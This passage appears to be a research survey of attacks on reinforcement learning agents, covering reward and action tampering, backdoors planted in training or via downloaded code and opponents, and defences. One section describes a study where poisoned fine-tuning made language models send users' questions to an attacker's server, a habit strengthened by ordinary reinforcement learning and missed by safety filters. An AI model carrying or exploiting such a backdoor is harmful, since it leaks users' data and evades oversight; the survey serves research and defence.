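They found a counterexample with rewards between 0 and 1, two states, A and B, and episodes of two steps. The learner can stay or switch states. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, while switching gives 1 in either state. The attacker wants the learner always to stay. Starting from A, that gives a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The table shows the total that the alternative, switching to B and then staying there, appears to give under each kind of tampering.

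| What the attacker does when the learner switches | Apparent total for switching, then staying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Reports a reward of 0 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Makes the learner stay in A | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Makes the learner stay in A and reports 0 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |

A false reward can't stop the learner from reaching state B, where the true reward for staying is 0.6. Swapping the action keeps the learner in state A but also gives it the target action's reward, so the two plans tie. Only combining the false reward with the swapped action makes the target strictly better. Liu and Lai's result doesn't apply here, because staying is the worst action.

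The ban on altering target actions matters for the reward attack. If every episode began in A, the learner would reach B only by switching, and the attacker could also cut the 0.6 with little extra tampering. If many episodes also begin in B, the true rewards for staying there soon outweigh the false ones, unless the attacker falsifies them throughout the run.

The combined attack needs no knowledge of the environment. Whenever the learner departs from the target, the attacker sends the target action to the environment and reports a reward of 0 to the learner. The learner ends up where the target action would have taken it but loses that action's reward, which is at least 0.25 in the example. A learner with regret on the order of √T can therefore depart only on the order of √T times. Rangi and colleagues also showed that no attack whose total corruption C grows more slowly than √T can succeed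 against every such learner. One robust learner has regret on the order of √T + C², which is sublinear under that condition. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds similar limits on tampering with actions or rewards alone when several agents learn together, and proposes a combined attack.

False rewards alone are enough if rewards are unbounded, since any reported reward below −0.1 for switching makes the alternative worth less than 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know where actions lead can subtract enough from the reward to cover the worst case. Under Rangi and colleagues' rule, an attacker with good estimates of the rewards would report slightly less than −0.5 here, a larger change than necessary.

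### The same swaps against a frozen policy and a learner

Suppose a frozen policy always picks the 0.6 arm, and an attacker replaces it with the 0.2 arm in 1,000 of a million rounds. The policy loses 0.4 each time, or 400 in all. Now suppose the attacker makes the same swap every time a learner picks the 0.6 arm, and the learner therefore picks it only 1,000 times. The learner loses the same 400, plus the 99,900 from the earlier example for picking the 0.5 arm in all the other rounds, when the attacker does nothing.

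In problems with several states, a swap can also hurt a frozen policy after the altered step. If the attacker swaps in a step off the cliff, the agent loses 100 in reward and has to walk from the start again. A frozen policy still makes the same choice the next time it reaches that cell. An agent that is still learning may instead conclude that stepping towards the goal makes it fall, and avoid that step even when nobody is interfering.

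If the bandit learner could check which arm actually produced each reward, it would record the low rewards under the 0.2 arm and keep choosing the 0.6 arm. The 1,000 swaps would then add about 400 to its normal regret, similar to the frozen policy's loss.

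## Backdoors planted in training and triggered in use

The attacks described so far needed access either while the victim was learning or after it had stopped, but a backdoor usually needs access at both times. During training, the attacker teaches the victim to respond to a trigger, such as a small grey square in the corner of the screen. Later, perhaps long after the developers have frozen the policy, someone shows the victim the trigger and it does what the attacker taught it.

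The attacker wants the victim to respond reliably to the trigger and, when the trigger is absent, to perform as well as an unpoisoned agent. Researchers usually measure reliability by the attack success rate, the share of triggered observations in which the victim takes the attacker's chosen action. They measure performance by comparing the victim's score without the trigger to that of an unpoisoned agent.

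The second aim makes ordinary testing ineffective. Developers test an agent by running it and checking its score, and a backdoored agent scores well when the trigger is absent. They are also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels with 256 grey levels can take about 5 × 10²¹ forms, not counting the places where it could appear.

### TrojDRL and fixed false rewards

In *TrojDRL* (2020), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues planted backdoors in agents learning five Atari games with the A3C algorithm. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added a grey square to the image and set the reward that followed to 1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. A stronger attacker could also replace the agent's action, but this made little difference in most of the games.

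The attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training images, or 0.025%. The agents then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the square was present, and played about as well as ordinary agents when it wasn't. In Breakout, backdoored agents that saw the square continuously lost a life after about 25 images on average, compared with 822 for an ordinary agent under the same conditions. In Crazy Climber, they lost a life after roughly 450 images, compared with 664 for an ordinary agent, though the backdoored agents scored nothing in that time.

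The penalty of −1 was essential. If the attacker only adds rewards of 1, the network learns to expect a high reward whenever the square appears, whatever action it takes, so it does not learn to prefer the target action. The backdoor in Breakout also failed when the attacker used all 20,000 images in one block at the start, middle or end of training. When the attacker altered a million images, the agent never learned to play the game properly, which would have exposed the attack.

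### SleeperNets and rewards that depend on the episode

TrojDRL uses the same two rewards in every triggered state. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that no such scheme can work in every environment, however large the two rewards are.

One problem is that the agent also counts future rewards. Suppose the target action ends the episode, while another action leads to more states where the trigger is present. With γ = 0.9, the target action is worth 1. The other action gives a reward of −1 now, but the agent can then collect 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The total is 8, so the agent chooses the other action. Scaling up the rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies the values of both actions by the same factor.

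The bonuses can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour. If the trigger appears at random and gives a bonus each time, the agent can collect more bonuses on a slow route to the goal than on a fast one. In Rathbun and colleagues' example, the agent switches to the slow route once γ exceeds 1 − β, where β is the share of states with the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only a learner with γ above 0.995 would make this mistake, so it is more a limit on the guarantee than a common failure.

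SleeperNets differs from TrojDRL in both the rewards it assigns and when it attacks. TrojDRL's attacker acts during the episode and must set each reward before seeing what follows. The SleeperNets attacker waits until the episode ends, then edits the record before the agent learns from it. The attacker can then see how much reward followed each step and cancel that amount, so that later rewards no longer influence the agent's choice of action. Both attackers need access to the machine where the agent trains.

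If the cancellation is exact, every policy π satisfies

V(triggered state) = π(target action | triggered state).

The value is therefore 1 for a policy that always takes the target action and lower for any other. Rathbun and colleagues also proved that the attack does not change any policy's value in states without the trigger, so a learner that finds the best policy for the poisoned problem learns both the backdoor and the best normal policy. The proof assumes that the learner finds this policy, that the attacker knows the true values, and that the trigger never appears naturally. In practice, the attacker estimates the values from the finished episode.

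They compared the two methods on six tasks, using the weaker form of TrojDRL. Normal return is the poisoned agent's score without the trigger, given as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's score and capped at 100%.

| Task | Poisoning budget | TrojDRL: success | TrojDRL: normal return | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: normal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
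| Q*bert | 0.03% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 73.0% | 26.6% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 57.2% | 91.4% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fixed rewards worked well enough on the Atari games but were much less reliable elsewhere. The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets because the table gives each attack's best result, from six combinations of settings for SleeperNets and two for TrojDRL. But the cancellation clearly matters on some tasks. Removing it cut SleeperNets' success rate on Car Racing from 100% to 22%, but made no difference on Breakout and Safety Car.

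Cancelling the effect of future rewards can require very large changes to the current ones, which a developer may notice when checking for outliers. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents Daze, an attack in which the attacker controls the simulator and leaves the rewards unchanged. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. In normal use, the poisoned agent scored 14,660, compared with 14,352 for an unpoisoned agent.

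### Backdoors from suppliers

Developers also download opponents for their agents to practise against, libraries of training code, and finished agents. Researchers have planted backdoors through all three.

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor using a downloaded opponent that makes only legal moves. As a trigger, the opponent occasionally does nothing for four steps. If the victim responds with a particular sequence of moves, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The attacker never has to forge a reward, because the victim earns a real one under the rules of the game.

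They tested this on three two-player Atari games with a trigger rate of 3%. Victims with memory responded to between 39% and 91% of triggers, and victims with a purely convolutional network responded to between 31% and 67%. The triggered behavior is probably harder to learn without memory because the reward arrives some time after the moves that earned it. In Boxing, an opponent that used 30% of its steps for the trigger cut the most susceptible victim's score from 82.6 to 13.1.

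The attack affected normal play, although Liu and colleagues describe it as stealthy. In Pong, one victim scored 15.3 against a normal opponent, compared with 18.9 for an agent trained without the attack. A developer without such an agent for comparison might not notice the difference. The backdoor was also hard to remove by further training against normal opponents. In the game Surround, 128,000 extra steps lowered the attack's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

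*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes the other two routes. The first attack, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, the library code that stores an agent's recent experience. Retraining from scratch doesn't help a developer who keeps using the same library, because the tampered code plants the backdoor again. The second attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a finished agent before the developer downloads it. Unlike most such attacks, it needs no training data or poisoned experience.

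On six Atari games, InfrectroRL produced the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered steps, and the agents kept 85% to 100% of their normal scores. TrojanentRL reached at least 96% in three games but at most 31% in the other three. In the same tests, TrojDRL reached 27% on Breakout, although Kiourti and colleagues had reported at least 99%.

### A printed patch on the floor

In most of these experiments, the attacker places the trigger directly in the agent's input. But someone attacking a real robot may only be able to put an object where its camera will see it. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, using a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The attacker couldn't alter the laser readings, which differed from run to run.

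Huang and colleagues trained the agents in a simulator, poisoning 5% of the data, and then ran them on the real robot. Their method, DGBA, uses a diffusion model to generate many versions of the patch, so the agent learns to respond to a family of patterns. BadRL, an earlier method, concentrates its changes on the states where the changes matter most. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without the patch, and the share in which it behaved as the attacker intended when it saw the patch.

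| Attack | PPO: reached goal | PPO: obeyed trigger | TRPO: reached goal | TRPO: obeyed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets, which never failed in simulation, did worst in this experiment. Its proof covers triggers that look the same to the agent every time, but a printed patch's appearance varies. Huang and colleagues blame the changing laser readings, but the lighting, the camera angle and the move from simulator to reality could also have weakened the trigger, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Besides its varied patches, DGBA had the advantage of training the policy directly towards the target action on triggered images, which requires more control than altering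 rewards or data.

### Triggers in stored datasets

*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) hid a backdoor in logs of simulated robots. The backdoor changes the victim's behaviour only when a trigger appears, whereas the poisoned datasets described earlier changed it all the time. The trigger sets one sensor reading to a high value that is ordinary by itself but doesn't fit the other readings. The attacker inserts it in the 5% of records with the largest TD errors and pairs it with harmful actions and high rewards.

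The choice of trigger and actions matters because offline learning algorithms are conservative and avoid actions that seldom occur in the data. A backdoor that relies on very unusual actions may therefore never be learned. The table shows average scores on the two-legged Walker2d when the trigger appears every 10 or every 20 steps. BAFFLE is an earlier attack that alters 10% of the records.

| Victim | Attack | No trigger | Every 20 steps | Every 10 steps |
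|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | BAFFLE | 3,402 | 3,234 | 1,336 |
| CQL | CS-GBA | 3,430 | 3,166 | 452 |
| IQL | BAFFLE | 1,227 | 896 | 511 |
| IQL | CS-GBA | 1,429 | 877 | 141 |
| BCQ | BAFFLE | 2,052 | 1,344 | 1,081 |
| BCQ | CS-GBA | 2,035 | 1,078 | 372 |

The CQL agent mostly recovered from one bad step in twenty but not from one in ten, so the attacker must be able to tamper with the sensor often. Poisoning more of the data isn't necessarily better for the attacker, because it can also lower the agent's normal score. When Zhao and colleagues altered 10% of the records, the CQL agent's normal score fell to 2,382 on Walker2d and from 1,941 to 937 on the one-legged Hopper.

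One comparison suggests that a false sensor reading does little harm without a backdoor. When the attacker chose the 5% of records at random, the same trigger every 10 steps lowered the CQL agent's score only from 3,485 to 2,972. Most of the fall to 452 therefore comes from what the agent learned.

### Planted weaknesses and natural ones

A trigger can look much like the altered pixels that defeated the Atari agents, but those pixels exploited a weakness left by ordinary training. The grey square works only because the attacker planted a weakness in the agent, and it has little effect on an ordinary one.

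A backdoor planted in training is easy to trigger in use. The attacker picks the trigger in advance and can make it as simple as a sticker. Whoever uses it later must know what to show but needs no computation or access to the network.

Tests for one weakness can therefore miss the other. A certificate that no pixel change of 1/255 can alter the agent's action doesn't cover a grey square trigger, which changes a few pixels by much more, so an agent could be certified this way on every frame of a game and still have a backdoor.

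### Searching for an unknown trigger

Kiourti and colleagues tried some defences from research on image classifiers on TrojDRL. Activation clustering is meant to separate poisoned training examples from clean ones by the activity they cause inside the network, but it failed to do so with only 0.025% of the images altered. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that pushes the network towards one output. It found something close to the grey square in a Breakout agent with a single target action, but failed when the backdoor made the agent act at random.

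Two defences designed for reinforcement learning, SHINE and BIRD, did better against TrojDRL. SHINE reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent to ignore it, and BIRD retrains the agent while constraining the activity inside its network. In tests by Vyas and colleagues, both defences brought agents attacked with TrojDRL back to about 20 points in Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, but agents attacked with InfrectroRL stayed at about −20. Both defences also require the network's weights, which developers don't have when they rent access to someone else's agent.

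Other defences watch the agent while it runs. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studied triggers in Breakout that look like a normal part of the game. Methods that clean up the image failed on these triggers, but the triggers still caused unusual activity inside the network. A classifier trained on normal play can flag this activity if the defender has the network's weights and some play known to be clean.

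A monitor of this kind may have a little time to react. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), backdoored agents typically fail only after at least 7 bad steps in a row in Atari games, and 10 in contests between simulated robots. A car that changes lanes at the wrong moment may leave the monitor less time.

Behavioural triggers are harder to spot because no single observation looks wrong. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), the trigger is an opponent that stands still for a while, after which the victim starts to lose. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for such triggers by playing the opponent's side in a simulator. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of look-ahead found in Go programs, to find sequences of moves that make the agent score badly, then replays the best candidates to check that they work reliably. Once the agent is in use, it checks for these sequences and, when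 one appears, plans a safer action for the next few steps.

The method needs a simulator, though Chen and colleagues say a moderately inaccurate one is enough. It doesn't need the agent's weights, retraining or clean data, and it handles both patch triggers and behavioural ones. In contests between simulated humanoids, it found triggers more than 99% of the time. The repair was less complete, raising the win rate from 35% to 53%.

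Plan2Cleanse treats anything that makes the agent score badly as a trigger, so it could also find natural weaknesses, such as the runner that fell over when its opponent lay on the ground. A defender would presumably be glad to know about those. A more serious limitation is that the search has no signal to guide it if the backdoor makes the agent do something harmful without lowering its reward. The repair also covers only triggers that the search has already found.

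### Ordinary training that strengthens a backdoor

Some backdoors raise the victim's score. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor in language models and found that ordinary reinforcement learning made it much stronger.

Developers often train a language model to imitate example answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for correct ones. Lai and colleagues poisoned only the first stage. They added examples in which the model sends the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply in its answer. The attacker runs the server and can therefore see every question the model sends. After the first stage, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of their answers, rarely enough that a tester could easily miss it. The second stage used clean questions and unaltered rewards, and the attacker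 had no access to the training process.

The reinforcement learning method GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares the scores. Suppose the model gives four answers, and only the one that used the server is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The answer that used the server is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below, so training makes the model more likely to use the server. The model then uses the server more often, which gives training more such answers to reinforce. The same process strengthens any useful habit, and using the server was useful here.

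Lai and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen didn't contact the server in the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so in almost every answer. Haiku's rate reached about 98%. The rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku on kinds of question that weren't part of the training. Accuracy on these questions rose to about 30% for both models, so a developer would have seen an apparent improvement.

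They also built a version in which the model is meant to contact the server only if the question contains a trigger, a common instruction for multiple-choice tests. The share of triggered questions on which Qwen contacted the server rose from about 1% to 30%, and it never did so on other questions. Haiku's share rose to about 73%, compared with roughly 7% on questions without the trigger.

The server can also change the model's answers when the model isn't using the server. In one test on Qwen, the server's replies included an instruction to copy a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer. Because the copied text was part of a correct answer, training reinforced it too. On new questions about printers, the share of answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%. In another test, the share of answers with insecure code rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% for an unpoisoned model. Haiku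 refused to copy the advertisement but kept sending questions to the server.

With a smaller share of poisoned examples in the first stage, the same reinforcement learning failed to strengthen the backdoor, probably because the model contacted the server too rarely for training to reward it. The experiment also favored the attacker because the server had the correct answer to every training and test question. A real server would make mistakes and earn the model less reward. Lai and colleagues consider the attack hard to carry out because it requires both poisoned data and a server that stays reachable throughout training.

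Existing safety filters were little help. Llama Guard, which screens for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, but none of those 13 had contacted the server. A language model that Lai and colleagues used as an auditor flagged 22, only one of them correctly. They expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably notice the calls. Blocking the model's access to outside servers during training would stop this version of the attack, because a model that can't reach the server gets no reward for trying.

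## One description of both kinds of attack, and where they differ

A backdoor attacker tampers first with what the victim learns and later with what it observes. The same mathematics covers both steps. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) treats the attacker as a controller, like a thermostat regulating a room's temperature.

### The attacker as a controller

A control problem has four parts:

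- a state x, which describes whatever the attacker wants to steer;
- an input u, here the change that the attacker makes;
- a rule for what happens next, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ);
- a cost for each step, which the attacker tries to keep low in total. It usually adds the size of the change to a penalty for results the attacker doesn't want.

Against a frozen policy that acts only on the current observation, the attacker needs to track only the state of the environment. If it knows where a robot is, it can work out how the robot will respond to any false reading, which is why the worst-case attacker in a state-adversarial MDP needs no memory. Against a learner, the attacker must also track the learner's internal state, because a false reward of 0 halves an average based on one earlier reward but barely changes an average of 10,000. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues set against Q-learning therefore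 tracks the latest step and the whole Q-table. For a bandit, Zhu uses the number of pulls and average reward of each arm, plus the arm just pulled.

This makes the problem much larger. Suppose a news site chooses between two articles and knows nothing about its readers. If its policy is frozen, the attacker faces the same situation at every visit. If the site is learning, its record consists of the number of clicks and non-clicks for each article. There are 176,851 possible records after 100 visits and about 168 million after 1,000. With ten articles, there are about 5 × 10²¹ after only 100 visits. A Q-table for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions has 400 entries, each of which can take any value, so the attacker can't list the possibilities.

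The attacker also has to plan ahead. In Zhu's bandit example, the attacker incurs a penalty of u² for changing a reward by u, plus a fixed penalty whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target. The learner has already pulled its arm when the attacker chooses u, so changing the reward can't avoid that round's fixed penalty. An attacker who considered only the current round would therefore never change anything. By contrast, an attacker who alters a video frame can make the agent choose a bad move immediately, so even a short-sighted attack can do damage.

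Planning is harder still when the attacker doesn't know what data will arrive next. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies this problem for ordinary machine learning, with a victim that updates its model after every example.

1. It estimates from past data which examples are likely to come next.
2. It imagines a short run of future examples and computes the series of changes that would steer the learner at the lowest cost.
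3. It makes only the first of those changes.
4. It sees the next example, improves its estimate and plans afresh.

The enchanting attack on Atari agents replanned in the same way, but it had to predict the game's next screens, and this attacker has to predict the learner's next model. An error of size ε in the estimated distribution of the data raises the attacker's total cost by at most

γ · C · ε / (1 − γ)²,

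where C is the largest possible cost of one step. With γ = 0.9, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.9, and the total can't exceed 10 anyway. With γ = 0.99 it is 99 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is nearly empty for an attacker who looks far ahead.

### Four kinds of tampering in one model

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of attack in a single model. The victim's policy is fixed, and in each step the attacker may change the state s, the observation o, the action a and the reward r, in that order. A state attack changes the real situation, for example by moving a robot, while an observation attack changes only what the robot perceives.

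At each point, the attacker can choose only from a list of permitted changes. The attacker's decision problem is also an MDP, whose state is what has happened so far in the current step: s, then (s, o), then (s, o, a), then (s, o, a, r). The attacker can forget all of this when the step ends. It makes four moves for each step the victim takes, so it uses a discount factor of γ^(1/4).

The attacker may score its success as −r, which rewards it for lowering the victim's reward, or as 1 whenever the victim takes the action that a target policy would take. So an attacker of a frozen policy can have a target policy too. In the −r score, r is the reward after tampering, so an attacker who can alter rewards can score well without changing the victim's behaviour.

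The size of the attacker's MDP grows only polynomially with the size of the original problem, provided that there are finitely many possible rewards or the attacker doesn't change the rewards. In either case, standard planning methods find the best attack efficiently. For example, with 100 states, 100 observations, 5 actions and 3 possible rewards, the attacker's MDP has at most 210,100 states. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the policy can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of trials.

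McMahan and colleagues extend the result to victims with a finite memory by adding that memory to the attacker's state. Finding the best attack is still efficient relative to the size of the victim's policy, but only if the policy is written as a full table with one row for every possible history. If each step has 20 possible outcomes and the victim remembers ten steps, the table has about ten trillion rows. A learner is in effect a policy with a very long memory, so the extension covers learners in principle but gives no practical way to find the best attack on one.

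There may be no efficient way to find the best attack in general. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a player repeatedly plays a game against the same opponent. The opponent learns with Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its past total reward. If the opponent's strategy were fixed, the player could just pick the move with the highest average payoff. Against Hedge, the paper proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal series of moves, even when the opponent learns very slowly. The proof uses a version of the travelling-salesman problem, in which the difficulty is choosing the order of the stops.

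*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) extends this to a broader class of learners and lists some easier cases, such as games in which each player has two moves and one player's gain is the other's loss. The theorems don't make the bandit attacks impractical, because an attacker who can edit rewards can make the target arm look best with little tampering, even if some other attack would need less.

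### Why defence is harder than attack

McMahan and colleagues' attacker knows the victim's policy and only has to find the best reply to it. The victim has to commit to a policy first, knowing that the attacker will reply this way. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

If the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient algorithm solves every case. The proof uses an attacker that must show one fixed false observation in each state, perhaps the same one for several states. The victim then faces an ordinary partially observable MDP, and finding good policies for those was already known to be hard. The attacker avoids this difficulty because it sees the true state.

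If the attacker can't falsify observations and the victim can see the true state, the best defence is efficient to compute for tasks of fixed length. The victim works backwards from the last step. For an attacker who replaces actions to do as much harm as possible, the value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of min over b of [ r(s, b) + expected V(s′) ],

where b is any action that the attacker may substitute for a. Suppose one action is worth 10, but the attacker can replace it with one worth 2. Another is worth 6, and the attacker can replace it only with one worth 5. The victim should choose the second, which guarantees 5. It gains nothing by choosing at random, because this attacker sees the action before replacing it. In Tessler and colleagues' noisy version of action attacks, random choices could help, since the adversary had to move without knowing the agent's choice.

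McMahan and colleagues illustrated the theory on a ten-by-ten grid with lava in some cells. The victim has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for every step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters lava, so the best possible score is 3. The attacker can tamper only in two unguarded regions, at the top right and the bottom left. False observations lowered the ordinary policy's score to −100, replaced actions lowered it to −160, and moving the victim itself lowered it only to 0. The best defence still scored 3, because it took a path between the two regions that was as short as the original one. If every path to the goal had crossed an unguarded region, the best defence might have been to stay in the starting corner.

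### How the two literatures differ

In practice, researchers on the two kinds of attack have chosen different victims and goals and have measured different things.

| | Decision-time attacks | Training-time attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual victim | A frozen policy, often a neural network | A bandit algorithm, a Q-learner or a program that trains on stored data |
| What the attacker tracks | The state of the environment | The state of the environment and what the learner believes |
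| Usual goal | Lower the victim's reward | Make the victim adopt a target arm or policy |
| Usual budget | A cap on each change | The total change over all rounds |
| Typical evidence | Scores in games and simulators | Proofs about regret and attack cost |
| How long the harm lasts | As long as the tampering, apart from lasting effects on the world | Until honest data outweigh the false data, or permanently if the policy is then frozen |

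Every row of the table has exceptions. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) points out that decision-time attackers have also tried to guide agents to particular states, as Lin and colleagues did. Qiu and colleagues poisoned stored data solely to lower the victim's score. Zhang and colleagues capped each false reward in their work on Q-learning, and Lin and colleagues limited the number of frames they attacked. The certificates for Atari agents are proofs about frozen policies, while most of the evidence on poisoning deep reinforcement learning comes from simulators.

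The difference in budgets makes results especially hard to compare. In the earlier bandit example, an attacker made the 0.5 arm look better than the 0.6 arm by changing the rewards by a total of only 200 over a million rounds. A cap of 0.05 per reward would allow a total change of 50,000, yet it would stop this attack, because the attacker could at most make the two arms look equal.

Harm to a learner can also end while the attack is still going on. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained deep Q-networks on Breakout and Pong. When the agents had nearly mastered the games, an attacker began altering frames they learned from, using the fast gradient sign method to change each pixel by at most 0.004. The agents' scores fell. When the attacker altered each frame with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4, the agents later recovered while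 the attack continued, but at probabilities of 0.8 and 1 they didn't recover before the experiment ended. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent needs enough altered frames in its stored experience before it can learn to cope with them.

### A learner with fixed weights

Some agents fit both columns of the table. One is the network mentioned earlier, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models). Its weights are fixed after training, but it still learns each new bandit problem from its record of pulls and rewards, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. An attacker can therefore mislead it by falsifying rewards even after training has ended.

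*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tests a defence against such attacks. The defence starts from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns from many tasks to predict the best action from a record of experience, and trains it further to produce AT-DPT.

1. The researchers draw 200 tasks and give each one its own attacker.
2. The network acts in every task. At each step it sees the attacker's false reward with probability ε and the true one otherwise.
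3. Each attacker learns to lower the true reward that the network earns, and pays a penalty if its changes exceed a budget.
4. The network learns to name the truly best action from the partly false record.
5. All of them repeat this for many rounds, and the network then faces new tasks with its weights fixed.

The first tests used bandits with five arms and 500 rounds. The attacker shifted the rewards of each arm by a fixed amount, and ε was 0.4. The table gives the average regret, measured on the true rewards. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167. In the last column, each algorithm faces attackers trained against it. crUCB is a version of UCB that discards extreme rewards.

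| Algorithm | No attack | Random shifts | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

AT-DPT did far better than the other methods against trained attackers, but no better than most of them against random shifts. It also did worse against random shifts than against trained attackers, which is odd for a defence against the worst case. The likely reason is that trained attackers follow patterns, such as making the best arm look bad, and the network has learned to infer the true rewards from these patterns. In separate tests on linear bandits, its regret was 2.5 under attack and 3.9 without an attack, although the difference is within the margin of error.

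An attacker that behaves differently may therefore do more harm, which fits the weakness against adaptive attackers described earlier. In the five-armed bandits with ε at 0.4, adaptive attackers raised AT-DPT's regret to 88.1. Training against them lowered it to 37.1 but raised the regret against the simpler attackers from 22.8 to 38.0.

In the navigation tests, the agent searched a five-by-five grid for two hidden goals, one worth 1 point per step and the other 2. Attackers could raise or lower a reward by 1, again in 40% of steps. Against attackers trained on each method, AT-DPT averaged 242 points, DPT 144 and Q-learning 225, but Q-learning reached its score only after 100 episodes of practice on the same grid. Without an attack, AT-DPT scored 267, about 13% less than DPT's 307. In a three-dimensional maze of coloured boxes, which the agent saw as small images, AT-DPT scored 105 under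 attack and PPO scored 84.

The method needs to know the best action in every training task. When the researchers replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best, regret under attack in the five-armed bandits rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

As with other learners, what matters is whether the falsified feedback changes the agent's later behaviour, not when training ended. But because this agent's weights are fixed, deleting the false record restores the original agent, whereas a network trained on false rewards keeps the damage in its weights.

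### Testing one defence against both kinds of attack

Few experiments test a single defence against both kinds of attack. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports one agent, RS-DQN, that resists strong attacks during training and afterwards. RS-DQN splits a deep Q-network into two networks. One learns the Q-values in the usual way. The other learns a policy that withstands small changes to the image, and this policy chooses the actions during training.

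Behzadan and Munir also tested their Atari agents after training had stopped, altering every frame with the same method and limit as before. Agents that had trained on altered frames held up better than ordinary ones. On unaltered frames, those that had recovered from the attack during training also played almost as well as ordinary agents. Here the poisoning worked as a kind of adversarial training. The result may not extend to an attacker who learns, because the same simple formula altered the frames in both training and testing.

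Exposure to tampering during training does not always help. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) trained simulated walking robots on stored data that included disturbed actions, then disturbed the actions of the trained policies. The extra data brought no significant improvement. These results may differ from Tessler and colleagues' because an online agent can try different responses to a disturbance and see which works, while an offline agent has only the responses in its data.

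Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct test in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*. Their agent, RDT, is a transformer that learns to predict the next action and reward in a stored run, and it has three defences.

1. During training, it randomly blanks out parts of its internal description of each input, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.
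2. It gives less weight to records that it predicts badly. If the error is δ, the weight is e^(−βδ²), so with β = 1 an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02.
3. When an error is far outside the usual range, it replaces the recorded action or reward with its own prediction.

Xu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the data for simulated robots and kitchen tasks. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, RDT averaged 57.8 when the corruption was random and 54.3 when it was designed to do harm. A plain transformer scored 45.1 and 41.7 respectively, and CQL, a standard offline method, scored below 4 in both cases. The datasets were deliberately small, which made the task especially hard for methods such as CQL.

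They then trained agents on data with randomly corrupted states, actions and rewards, and also falsified the trained agents' observations. RDT's scores stayed fairly stable. RORL, a method designed to withstand false observations, failed on these tasks because the corrupted data had already spoiled its training.

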